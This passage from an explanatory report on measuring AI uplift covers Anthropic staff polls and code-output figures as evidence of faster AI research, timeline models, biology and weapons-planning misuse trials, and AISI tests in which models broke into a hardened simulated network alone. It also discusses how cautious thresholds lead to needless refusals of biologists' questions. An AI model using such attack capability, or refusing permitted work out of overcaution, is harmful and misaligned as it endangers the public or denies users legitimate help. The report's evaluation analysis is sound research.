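| 4 times (Anthropic staff poll, spring 2026) | 2.14 | 1.76 | 1.34 | 2.09 |
| 12 times (staff polls, October 2026) | 3.92 | 2.95 | 1.74 | 4.13 |

The exponents matter a great deal for a 12-fold labour gain, though hardly at all for a small one. Greenblatt trusts this kind of formula only for increases below about 30-fold. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, the benefit of extra labour would level off sooner.

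The formula also reduces the relative error in the first number. If staff report a fourfold gain but the true gain is twofold, the estimated pace is 1.76 instead of 1.31, so an error of 100% becomes one of 35%. But the estimated extra progress due to AI is 0.76 instead of 0.31, about two and a half times what it should be.

The effect on Greenblatt's forecast is larger than the formula suggests. In spring 2026, his median estimate was that an automated coder was four years away. An automated coder is an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. If he came to believe that Anthropic's labour gain was fourfold, he would cut his estimate to about 1.3 years. Speeding up progress from 1.18 to 1.76 times the old pace would by itself cut it only to about 2.7 years, and probably not even that far, because the original forecast already allowed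 for some acceleration. Greenblatt says that nearly all of the change would come from concluding that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought.

So it matters what the staff meant by their answers. A fourfold gain across the whole job would be strong evidence that AI can do most of what researchers do, but a fourfold uplift on new tasks would be much weaker evidence. A forecaster who mistook the second for the first would put the date years too early.

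### How much uplift would double the pace

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a threshold for extra concern. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which Greenblatt quotes, the company estimated that such a doubling would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". The staff poll gave a figure of 4, which implies a required uplift of about 40.

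Greenblatt's formula requires only a 5.3-fold labour gain to double the pace of progress, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8-fold. Under his formula, a 40-fold gain would multiply the pace by 5.4. A requirement of 40-fold would imply an exponent on labour of about 0.25, just below the range he considers plausible. He acknowledges that Anthropic may instead have meant that its poll would show a 40-fold gain by the time the pace had doubled.

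Later events make the estimate of 40 look too high. Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic said it was close to its threshold for drastically accelerated progress. The gain that staff reported had risen only from 4 to 12 since the spring.

The central estimates in METR's October assessment imply that AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its old level. Under Greenblatt's formula, that pace implies a labour gain of 4.2 times, compared with 6.8 under Cotra's simpler assumptions and 12 in the polls. Either the staff's figure of 12 is not a serial labour acceleration, or computing power limits research more than Greenblatt assumes. There isn't enough data to tell which explanation is right.

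### Inferring the gain from eight times as much code

Output records avoid some of the problems with polls. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it.

In mid-2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI doesn't speed up the other half. The simplest version of the model is

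researcher gain = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 1.77 times as fast and AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Researchers might be able to use extra code in place of other work, for example by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Or extra code might be nearly useless without more thinking. As in the model of software releases by Demirer and colleagues, σ measures how easily one input replaces the other, and the simple formula assumes that it is 1. For other values, Kwa uses the equations

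U^(σ − 1) = β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

where U is the researcher gain and g is the speed-up in coding per hour. Surprisingly, σ makes almost no difference when M is 8.

If code easily replaces other work, researchers spend more of their time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code by coding only about five times as fast. If code is a poor substitute, their other work becomes the bottleneck and they spend less time coding. They must then code more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and coding that fast frees many hours for the rest of the job. The overall gain is similar in both cases.

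The agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that a small change in σ has no effect on the estimate when M is e², about 7.4, and eight happens to be close to that. A newer figure is not. Anthropic's October securities filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, which TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) presents in its title as 45 times higher productivity. Kwa's equations give these results for the two figures:

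| σ | Coding speed-up if M = 8 | Time now spent coding if M = 8 | Researcher gain if M = 8 | Researcher gain if M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times | 12.2 times |

With 45 times as much code, the result depends heavily on σ. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend coding. In the model, for M = 45, that share is about 4% when σ is 0.5 and 96% when σ is 2, and both figures are hard to believe.

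Even with the eightfold figure, the estimate depends strongly on β, which Kwa chose based on what colleagues found reasonable. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the gain would be 1.9-fold, and if they spent 70%, it would be 4.3-fold.

### Code that adds less than it seems to

Kwa's calculation treats each new line of code as equivalent to an old one, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Ten developers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their AI-assisted changes added 1.83 times as many lines (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which reduces the researcher gain from 2.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5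 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times that level.

AI also seems to help most with low-stakes code. Kwa tested a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code, and the gain fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to about 1.8 to 2.1 times.

Some of the new code would not have been written without AI. At METR, people have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check. These are the "Cadillac tasks" from METR's work on task substitution. Kwa's model accounts for some of them by giving each extra piece of code a lower value than the last. But it also assumes that researchers stop coding when something else would be more useful, and people who enjoy working with agents may keep coding past that point. The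 METR developers who misjudged their own speed show that people can also be wrong about when AI is worth using.

Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents was probably more than 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks this estimate puts too much weight on one metric. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, which leaves about 2.7 times as much real code. The simple formula then gives a gain of 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess for the same spring.

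Rush also questions which population the figure describes. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as a contributor, and the eightfold figure is a ratio of averages, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the increase. If those people mostly build products, the company's research may have sped up much less than its code output suggests. Kwa's estimate could also be too low. If AI made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, for instance, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

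The 45-fold figure deserves more suspicion than the eightfold one. It would require code per engineer to have grown more than fivefold in about three months, and METR's measurements give no evidence that research sped up nearly as much. Most of the increase is probably code that was not worth writing before.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI first automates coding, then the choice of experiments, and finally its own improvement. The December 2025 version extrapolated METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI can complete, to predict when an automated coder would arrive.

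It also showed how sensitive such forecasts are to early uplift. With median settings, the group's previous model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and it used larger gains from early AI systems, partly because of a bug. Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research added about another year.

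The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had again moved his median forecast for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster.

The newest version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives the most weight to coding uplift instead. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, but the group is less uncertain about the uplift such a coder would provide. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) likewise suggests that rough estimates of uplift could narrow a forecast more than time horizons do.

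A simplified version of the new model has just three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers at the leading company 2 times as fast today, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The waiting time is

months = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) / (gain today − 1))

or 5 × log₂(19), which is about 21 months. Changing the inputs gives:

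| Gain today | Doubling time | Months to a 20-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 44 |
| 1.75 times | 5 months | 23 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 |
| 4 times | 5 months | 13 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 4 times | 2 months | 5 |

Moderate errors in today's gain have a limited effect on the wait, because halving the gain above 1 adds only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. The final threshold matters less, since raising it from 20 to the full model's 32 adds under four months.

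A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected to using such a threshold at all. They argued that however much AI speeds up programmers, it might still produce nothing without them, so the evidence should be about AI working alone. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable sign of how much is left to automate. That seems plausible for most of the work, but a small part that only humans can do could keep programmers employed long after the average gain had passed 20.

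The full model also simulates growth in computing power and the feedback from faster research. Another commenter says the model's uplift-based forecast for the automated coder has a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is less convincing because they chose many of the inputs by judgement. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that one of them had seen the simplified model's results before choosing his uplift settings.

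### Errors that make forecasts too fast or too slow

Kokotajlo's estimate of today's gain draws on sources with opposite biases. He treats the 1.04-fold speed-up among new recruits in METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound, because that trial lost many of the keenest AI users. The recruits also didn't work at the leading AI company, which the forecast is about. Using 1.04 as the estimate would probably make the forecast too slow, by almost two years in the simplified model.

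The fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll comes from the right kind of company, but it may reflect uplift on new tasks. Using a gain of 4 in the forecast would bring the date forward by eight months. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is close to the geometric mean of 1.04 and 4, but this supports his estimate only if the opposite biases in those two figures are about the same size.

Errors in the trend could matter more. The AI Futures Project estimates the trend from two Anthropic surveys, where the reported gain rose from 1.25 to 4 times in about seven months. That implies a doubling time of about two months, which the group lengthens to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, to five months, out of respect for colleagues who think growth is slower.

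The group argues that exaggeration by staff would not distort the trend much unless it had grown over time. Both the exaggeration and the gap between speed and value may well have grown. If the earlier answer was accurate but the true gain in spring was 1.75 times, the doubling time would be 4.4 months instead of two. A forecast based on the uncorrected survey answers would then predict much faster progress than is warranted.

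The choice of respondents could have had the opposite effect, making growth look slower than it was. The earlier survey covered people among the top 30 users of Claude Code, while the later one covered 130 staff. If heavy users gained more than their colleagues, an earlier survey of staff comparable to the later group would have given a figure below 1.25.

Greenblatt would rather survey employees who have thought carefully about the definition of uplift than an unbiased sample of staff. This makes sense because serial labour acceleration describes the company as a whole, and the average of individual speed-ups can be a poor estimate of it. If every programmer becomes four times as fast but the same few people must still approve each experiment, a representative poll could show a fourfold gain even though research speeds up far less. But the employees who have thought most about AI's effect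 on research may also be the most convinced that it is large, so their estimates would need checking against what the company produced.

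## Biology and cyber uplift trials and the attackers they stand for

Forecasters can survey the AI company employees whose gains they want to know about, but researchers who study misuse have to test lawful volunteers in place of attackers. They give the volunteers tasks that require similar skills but produce nothing dangerous. The resulting estimates can be too high or too low for real attackers.

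### Early trials of written plans

The first trials tested planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In RAND's 2024 study, 15 "cells" playing attackers planned a biological attack, and some, chosen at random, had a language model as well as the internet. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between cells with and without a model (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023.

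OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 in the same year had 50 experts and 50 students. It showed at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant once OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4 gave a much larger figure. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But each condition had only 8 to 10 people, and Gupta and colleagues list no test of statistical significance. In groups this small, one person's score can change the ratio considerably. If ten people without AI averaged 20 points and ten with it averaged 50, the ratio would be 2.5, but it would fall to 2 if one person in the first group had scored 70 instead of 20.

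### Novices on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with only the internet or with the internet and several leading models from mid-2025. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, under one condition or the other.

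Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The odds of a right answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of getting it right, so

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

with p₁ for people with AI and p₀ for people without. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The difference matters when someone applies the result to a more capable attacker. If a person would succeed half the time without AI, the same odds ratio would raise their success rate to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

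Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so their scores don't show what an expert could do with AI.

The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. An attacker who had learned when to trust a model could therefore gain more than these volunteers did.

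AI did not improve scores on one task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper. People with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without. AI helps partly by finding the right source, which is of little use to people who already have it.

This trial has many questions but few participants. Its ten non-scientists answered the written questions, which make up six of the eight problem sets. Some participants had previously worked on testing or prompting language models, and the interval around 4.16 doesn't account for the possibility that people with this experience use AI unusually well.

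### Novices in a real laboratory

Laboratory trials are slower and much rarer. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory biology experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. On their first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

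After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes among the five people in the control group, but its account of the individual attempts includes only two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what a novice could do alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial by the research group Active Site. It recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, 81% of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model the skills needed to make a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers turned off, while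 the other 76 had only the internet.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

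Other results slightly favour AI. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%, p = 0.059) and did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site chose this analysis after the main results came in, so it carries less weight than a planned one.

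### Why gains on paper may not reach the bench

With AI, novices became about 3.5 times as accurate on the computer tasks, but only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. The two trials used many of the same models, so better models can't explain the difference. The trials differed in participants and scoring, but laboratory work also has features that would shrink the gain.

Much of the lab work depends on steady hands and on recognising what healthy cells look like, which people learn better by watching than by reading. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. While planning the Los Alamos pilot, researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none.

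Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. In the Active Site trial, models often made mistakes about which materials a task required. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to order the right materials. A mistake that would lose one mark in a written test can waste several days in a laboratory.

Finally, a written test gives credit for each correct answer, while a laboratory project succeeds only if every stage works. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of having a correct plan from 30% to 90%, and one in ten people with a correct plan can carry it out. The chance of success then rises from 3% to 9%. In a trial with 77 people per group, about two would succeed without AI and seven with it, a difference that would often not be statistically significant. If the control group had enough time to raise its chance of a correct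 plan to 80%, the success rates would be 8% and 9%, and the benefit of AI would almost disappear.

The benefit in laboratory work may not stay small. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, since models are improving and people are learning to use them better.

### Amazon's threshold study

The largest study again assessed written plans. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, of Amazon and Nemesys Insights, reported testing a pre-release model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

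The study invited over 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 were usable after vetting, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. To qualify, people generally needed at least one college-level course in a relevant science but could not have completed a degree in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum coursework requirement.

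Gupta and colleagues left out unskilled people because they could not act on a model's instructions, and experts because they could already plan an attack. These exclusions fit the study's purpose, which was to inform a decision about people whom a model might newly enable. Their other reason for leaving out experts, that including them would inflate the measured uplift, is weaker, because expertise would raise scores both with and without AI and so cancel out in the comparison. With both groups excluded, the result applies only to beginners with some scientific training.

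The researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. Balancing the groups protects internal validity, but it doesn't ensure that participants have the same mix of experience as attackers. For example, if experienced users gain 20 points and beginners gain 5, a study with equal numbers of each will find an average gain of 12.5 points, which understates the gain for an attacker who uses AI every day.

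One group planned an attack with only a search engine. A second group had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second day. Experts then graded every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The comparisons measure two kinds of uplift, which the paper calls generative (writing a new plan) and revisionist (improving an existing one).

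The model provides "material uplift" if, on at least one measure of plan quality, both comparisons pass two tests:

- the scores rise by at least 10% of the scale's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100
- the rise is statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons

To exceed the overall threshold in a domain, the model must also give expert-level instruction in at least 10% of the sampled cases and practical scientific instruction in at least 70% of the plans. The plans must also seem likely enough to succeed, compared with the record of known plots.

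| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Likely enough to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

The model easily met the requirement for practical instruction in every domain, at 96% or more. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift, mainly in the technical quality of new plans. The developers then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

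A "no" in the table is not evidence that the model didn't help. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the study tests 20 measures, with 45 people using AI and 90 not using it. The observed gain would then have to be at least about 11 points to be significant. The study would miss a true gain of 10 points more than half the time, even though its own rule counts a gain that large as meaningful. Requiring both kinds of uplift makes a positive result even less likely.

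The revisionist comparison may instead overstate the model's effect. People who revised their plans got both the model and four more hours to work on them, and no group got the extra hours without the model, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra time.

The expert ratings of success are also doubtful as probabilities, though they may still rank plans correctly. For radiological plans, experts put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 23% and the chance of mass casualties at 21%, which implies that about nine in ten deliveries would cause mass casualties. Of 42 known radiological plots, three led to a delivery and none caused 100 or more casualties.

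### How the volunteers differ from attackers

Volunteers and attackers differ in many ways that affect how often they succeed, both with and without AI. A trial can therefore badly underestimate what attackers can do and still give a roughly correct estimate of how much AI adds.

A skilled attacker has less to learn from a model, but is better at asking it questions and spotting its mistakes. A trial of novices could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps experts. Small trials also tend to miss rare talent. If one person in 500 could succeed with AI and nobody could without it, a group of 77 would have only a 14% chance of including such a person.

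Trials probably understate how much AI helps a determined attacker, because volunteers are less motivated. In the Active Site trial's cell-growing task, AI raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points among all participants and by 17 among those who attended nearly every session. This is weak evidence, because people who kept attending may have differed in other ways. However, fear of discovery could reduce the benefit to a real attacker, who may avoid asking a commercial chatbot anything incriminating.

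A longer trial could raise or lower the estimate of AI's benefit. An attacker with a year might find without AI what they could have learned from a model in a day, in which case a short trial's estimate is too high. But where almost nobody finishes, as in the Active Site trial, a longer trial might reveal a benefit that a short one misses. Gupta and colleagues partly allowed for time by telling graders not to mark down brief notes if the writer could clearly have supplied the details.

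Most of the volunteers worked alone, but attackers may work in groups. A model is most useful to someone who lacks a specialist colleague, so a trial of lone novices probably overstates the uplift for a well-staffed group, even though the group is more dangerous overall. However, a group needs only one member who is very good with AI, and the volunteers' average result does not capture that advantage.

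An attacker's funding matters because the trials often provide what an attacker would have to buy. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to set up a lab. A poor attacker might never manage to set one up, so the trial probably overstates how many extra successes AI would give such people. For a well-funded group, free equipment is a reasonable assumption. Participants in the threshold study were instead told to plan within a fixed budget of $7,500 in three domains and $75,000 in the nuclear one.

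The estimates are probably too low for attackers who prepare carefully, because those attackers would have more practice with AI than the volunteers had. Active Site's volunteers had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. However, the trial found no clear sign that people with more experience of language models gained more, or that heavier users succeeded more often. It could test this only on the cell-growing task, so it could easily have missed a real advantage.

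For a patient, well-funded group with AI experience, some of these biases make the trials overstate the uplift and others make them understate it, so the net effect is unclear.

### Hacking trials with human participants

Cyber trials can use more realistic stand-ins for attackers, because many people practise hacking legally. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. They spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both the search engine and Llama 3. Everyone used the model second, so practice, fatigue or an easier second challenge could look like an effect of AI. Randomising the order would have separated these effects from the model's.

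*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studies 41 people who used AI during a live 24-hour hacking contest. Contestants are probably closer to real attackers than paid students are, since they compete by choice and have a reason to keep going. They also volunteered to use AI, so they may be keener on it than other hackers. The researchers ran AI agents without human help on the same challenges, so we can ask whether the people added anything.

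RAND has also run trials with human participants. Its *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends measuring uplift on the tasks that hold attackers back most, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. An average over many tasks could hide such a gain.

A later commentary, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reports that both novices and fairly technical users had found the harder challenges very difficult with 2025 chatbots. It argues that anyone who can install Claude Code can now attempt such complex tasks. If so, the results of the earlier trials are out of date regardless of how participants were sampled, because the user's own skill matters much less.

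### A simulated network and no human attacker

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. Extra computing can replace some of the operator's skill. AISI found that letting models process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59% and required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator".

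In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported success on a far better protected network, which had taken five months to build and, unlike earlier ranges, contained no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

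The models received only an objective and worked alone, so no volunteer's skill, motivation or practice with AI can bias this result. Chance also matters little, because twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. But all the runs took place on one network, so the main doubt is whether the result carries over to other settings.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they could skip an early stage of the attack. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features.

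Other differences could make the result an underestimate. The network followed many cyber defence best practices that plenty of real companies do not. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding it could improve its performance. The lack of cloud services, which most organisations now use, could bias the result either way.

As a hypothetical illustration of the first two gaps, suppose an attacker gains equivalent starting access to one company in ten, and active defenders stop half of the attacks that follow. The success rate would fall from 100% to 5%, but at $168 per attempt, twenty attempts would cost $3,360 and produce one success on average. Cheap attempts could therefore make up for a low success rate, provided the attacker tries different companies and the first failures do not lead to an arrest or a warning to the other companies.

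A perfect score on one target is a poor estimate of a model's success on others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which took over AISI's network every time, succeeded on 39% of the "hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on none of the "elite" ones. These results don't contradict AISI's, because finding new flaws in real products is a different task from taking over a network.

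AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. If a novice who could never have broken into the network started the model and left it alone, the uplift on that network would be close to the model's success rate. A novice who interfered might do worse, as many did on the computer-based biology tasks. An expert who could already break in would gain less in success rate, but could still gain a great deal in speed, cost and the number of networks attacked at once.

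## How safety cases use uplift estimates

A company about to release a model can use results like these in its safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers keep each one up to date from the start of a system's development until the system's retirement.

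The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. For misuse, the equivalent claim is that the model can't give people enough help for them to cause serious harm, and uplift trials test that claim fairly directly. If a model is too capable for this argument, the company needs a different one, usually that its safeguards will stop people from getting dangerous help.

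### An inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about hacking, which is an argument that a model isn't capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. The steps below follow the paper's example but use invented scores.

The argument starts from a threat, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Here, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test for at least the easiest threats, because a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. This advice depends on a result from novices carrying over to experts, who may be better at getting useful answers out of the same model.

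The threshold is the skill level of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer can't test attacks on a real power grid, so it chooses substitute tasks, such as puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. It then measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on these tasks with only internet search. If non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%, a model could triple the non-experts' score to 30% and still pass. If the apprentices who took the test were unusually good, the threshold would be too lenient.

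In the trial, non-experts attempt the tasks with the model's help. Goemans and colleagues also allow automated tests without human participants, and work through one in more detail. For trials with people, they say the developer has to consider whether participants are as skilled and determined as the attackers they represent. Here they most openly treat volunteers as stand-ins for real users.

Suppose non-experts with the model solve 18% of the tasks, a gain of 8 points. The developer has also left a margin by setting the limit at 30% instead of 40%. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds because attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did, for instance by training it further on private data. The same margin has to cover any difference between volunteers and attackers. In this example, real attackers would reach the apprentices' level of 40% if they gained 30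 points, 3.75 times as much as the volunteers.

The developer concludes that the model can't raise non-experts to the level of apprentices for this kind of attack, and repeats the process for other threats. For kinds of attack that nobody can list in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release. The conclusion covers everyone who uses the model after release, including people with more practice, better software and no time limit.

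Goemans and colleagues call the known ways such an argument can fail "defeaters". One is that commercial pressure may tempt testers to pick tasks on which the model does badly. They also note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability instead. If an argument relied on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five held would be 59%. If one failed, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it was.

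### When the average hides the people who matter

An inability argument can also fail because it uses the wrong average. If 90 of 100 novices gain nothing from a model and the other 10 become 30 percentage points more likely to succeed at a dangerous task, the average gain is 3 points, which a developer might reasonably call small.

People who seek out the model to cause harm may be more like the 10 volunteers who benefit from it than the 90 who don't. They have a reason to practise, to keep trying after a bad answer and to learn which answers to trust. If all of them are like the 10, 100 attackers would achieve 30 extra successes instead of 3. If 60 of them are, the figure would be 18. This is selection on gains again, but here the attackers select themselves, so the trial may underestimate how much they gain. It is uncertain whether attackers do gain more, and the Active Site laboratory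 trial was too small to show whether experience with AI helps.

Using the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average is more cautious, but it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a trial has 100 novices with AI and 100 without, a tenth of each group are the responsive kind, and everyone would succeed 10% of the time without AI. A typical result would be an average gain of 3 points with an upper limit of about 12. That limit is still far below the responsive novices' gain of 30 points, because the interval allows only for chance in estimating the average.

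A developer can instead test the subgroup likely to gain most. Because a trial can't show which individuals gained, researchers have to define the subgroup by something they record beforehand, such as months of heavy AI use. In the trial of 200, the subgroup would have only 10 people on each side, and its estimated gain of 30 points would have an interval from about −6 to 66. Recruiting 100 such people for each side would narrow the interval to about 19 to 41.

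Picking out the top subgroup after the trial is riskier. Even if the model helped nobody, dividing the same 200 people into ten subgroups would produce a top subgroup with a gain of roughly 20 points by chance.

### The cost of too much caution

Harmless models are also more likely to fail stricter tests. Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if the upper confidence limit on the average gain is below 10 percentage points. With 100 people in each group and a 10% success rate, about a third of models that give no help would fail this test. With 400 in each group, under 1% would. Combining small trials with cautious rules therefore leads to unnecessary safeguards that hinder legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses.

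Someone looking only at the Active Site trial's main estimate would have called the models harmless, even though the estimate's upper limit allowed for more than a doubling of the success rate.

Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their template because they assume that someone has already weighed them in deciding how much risk is acceptable. That decision should depend partly on the benefits people would lose to precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop weapons. It therefore released the model with added protections aimed at a narrow set of questions about weapons. If such protections turn out to be unnecessary, they do much less harm than withholding a model from everyone, so weaker evidence of danger can justify them.

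### METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey

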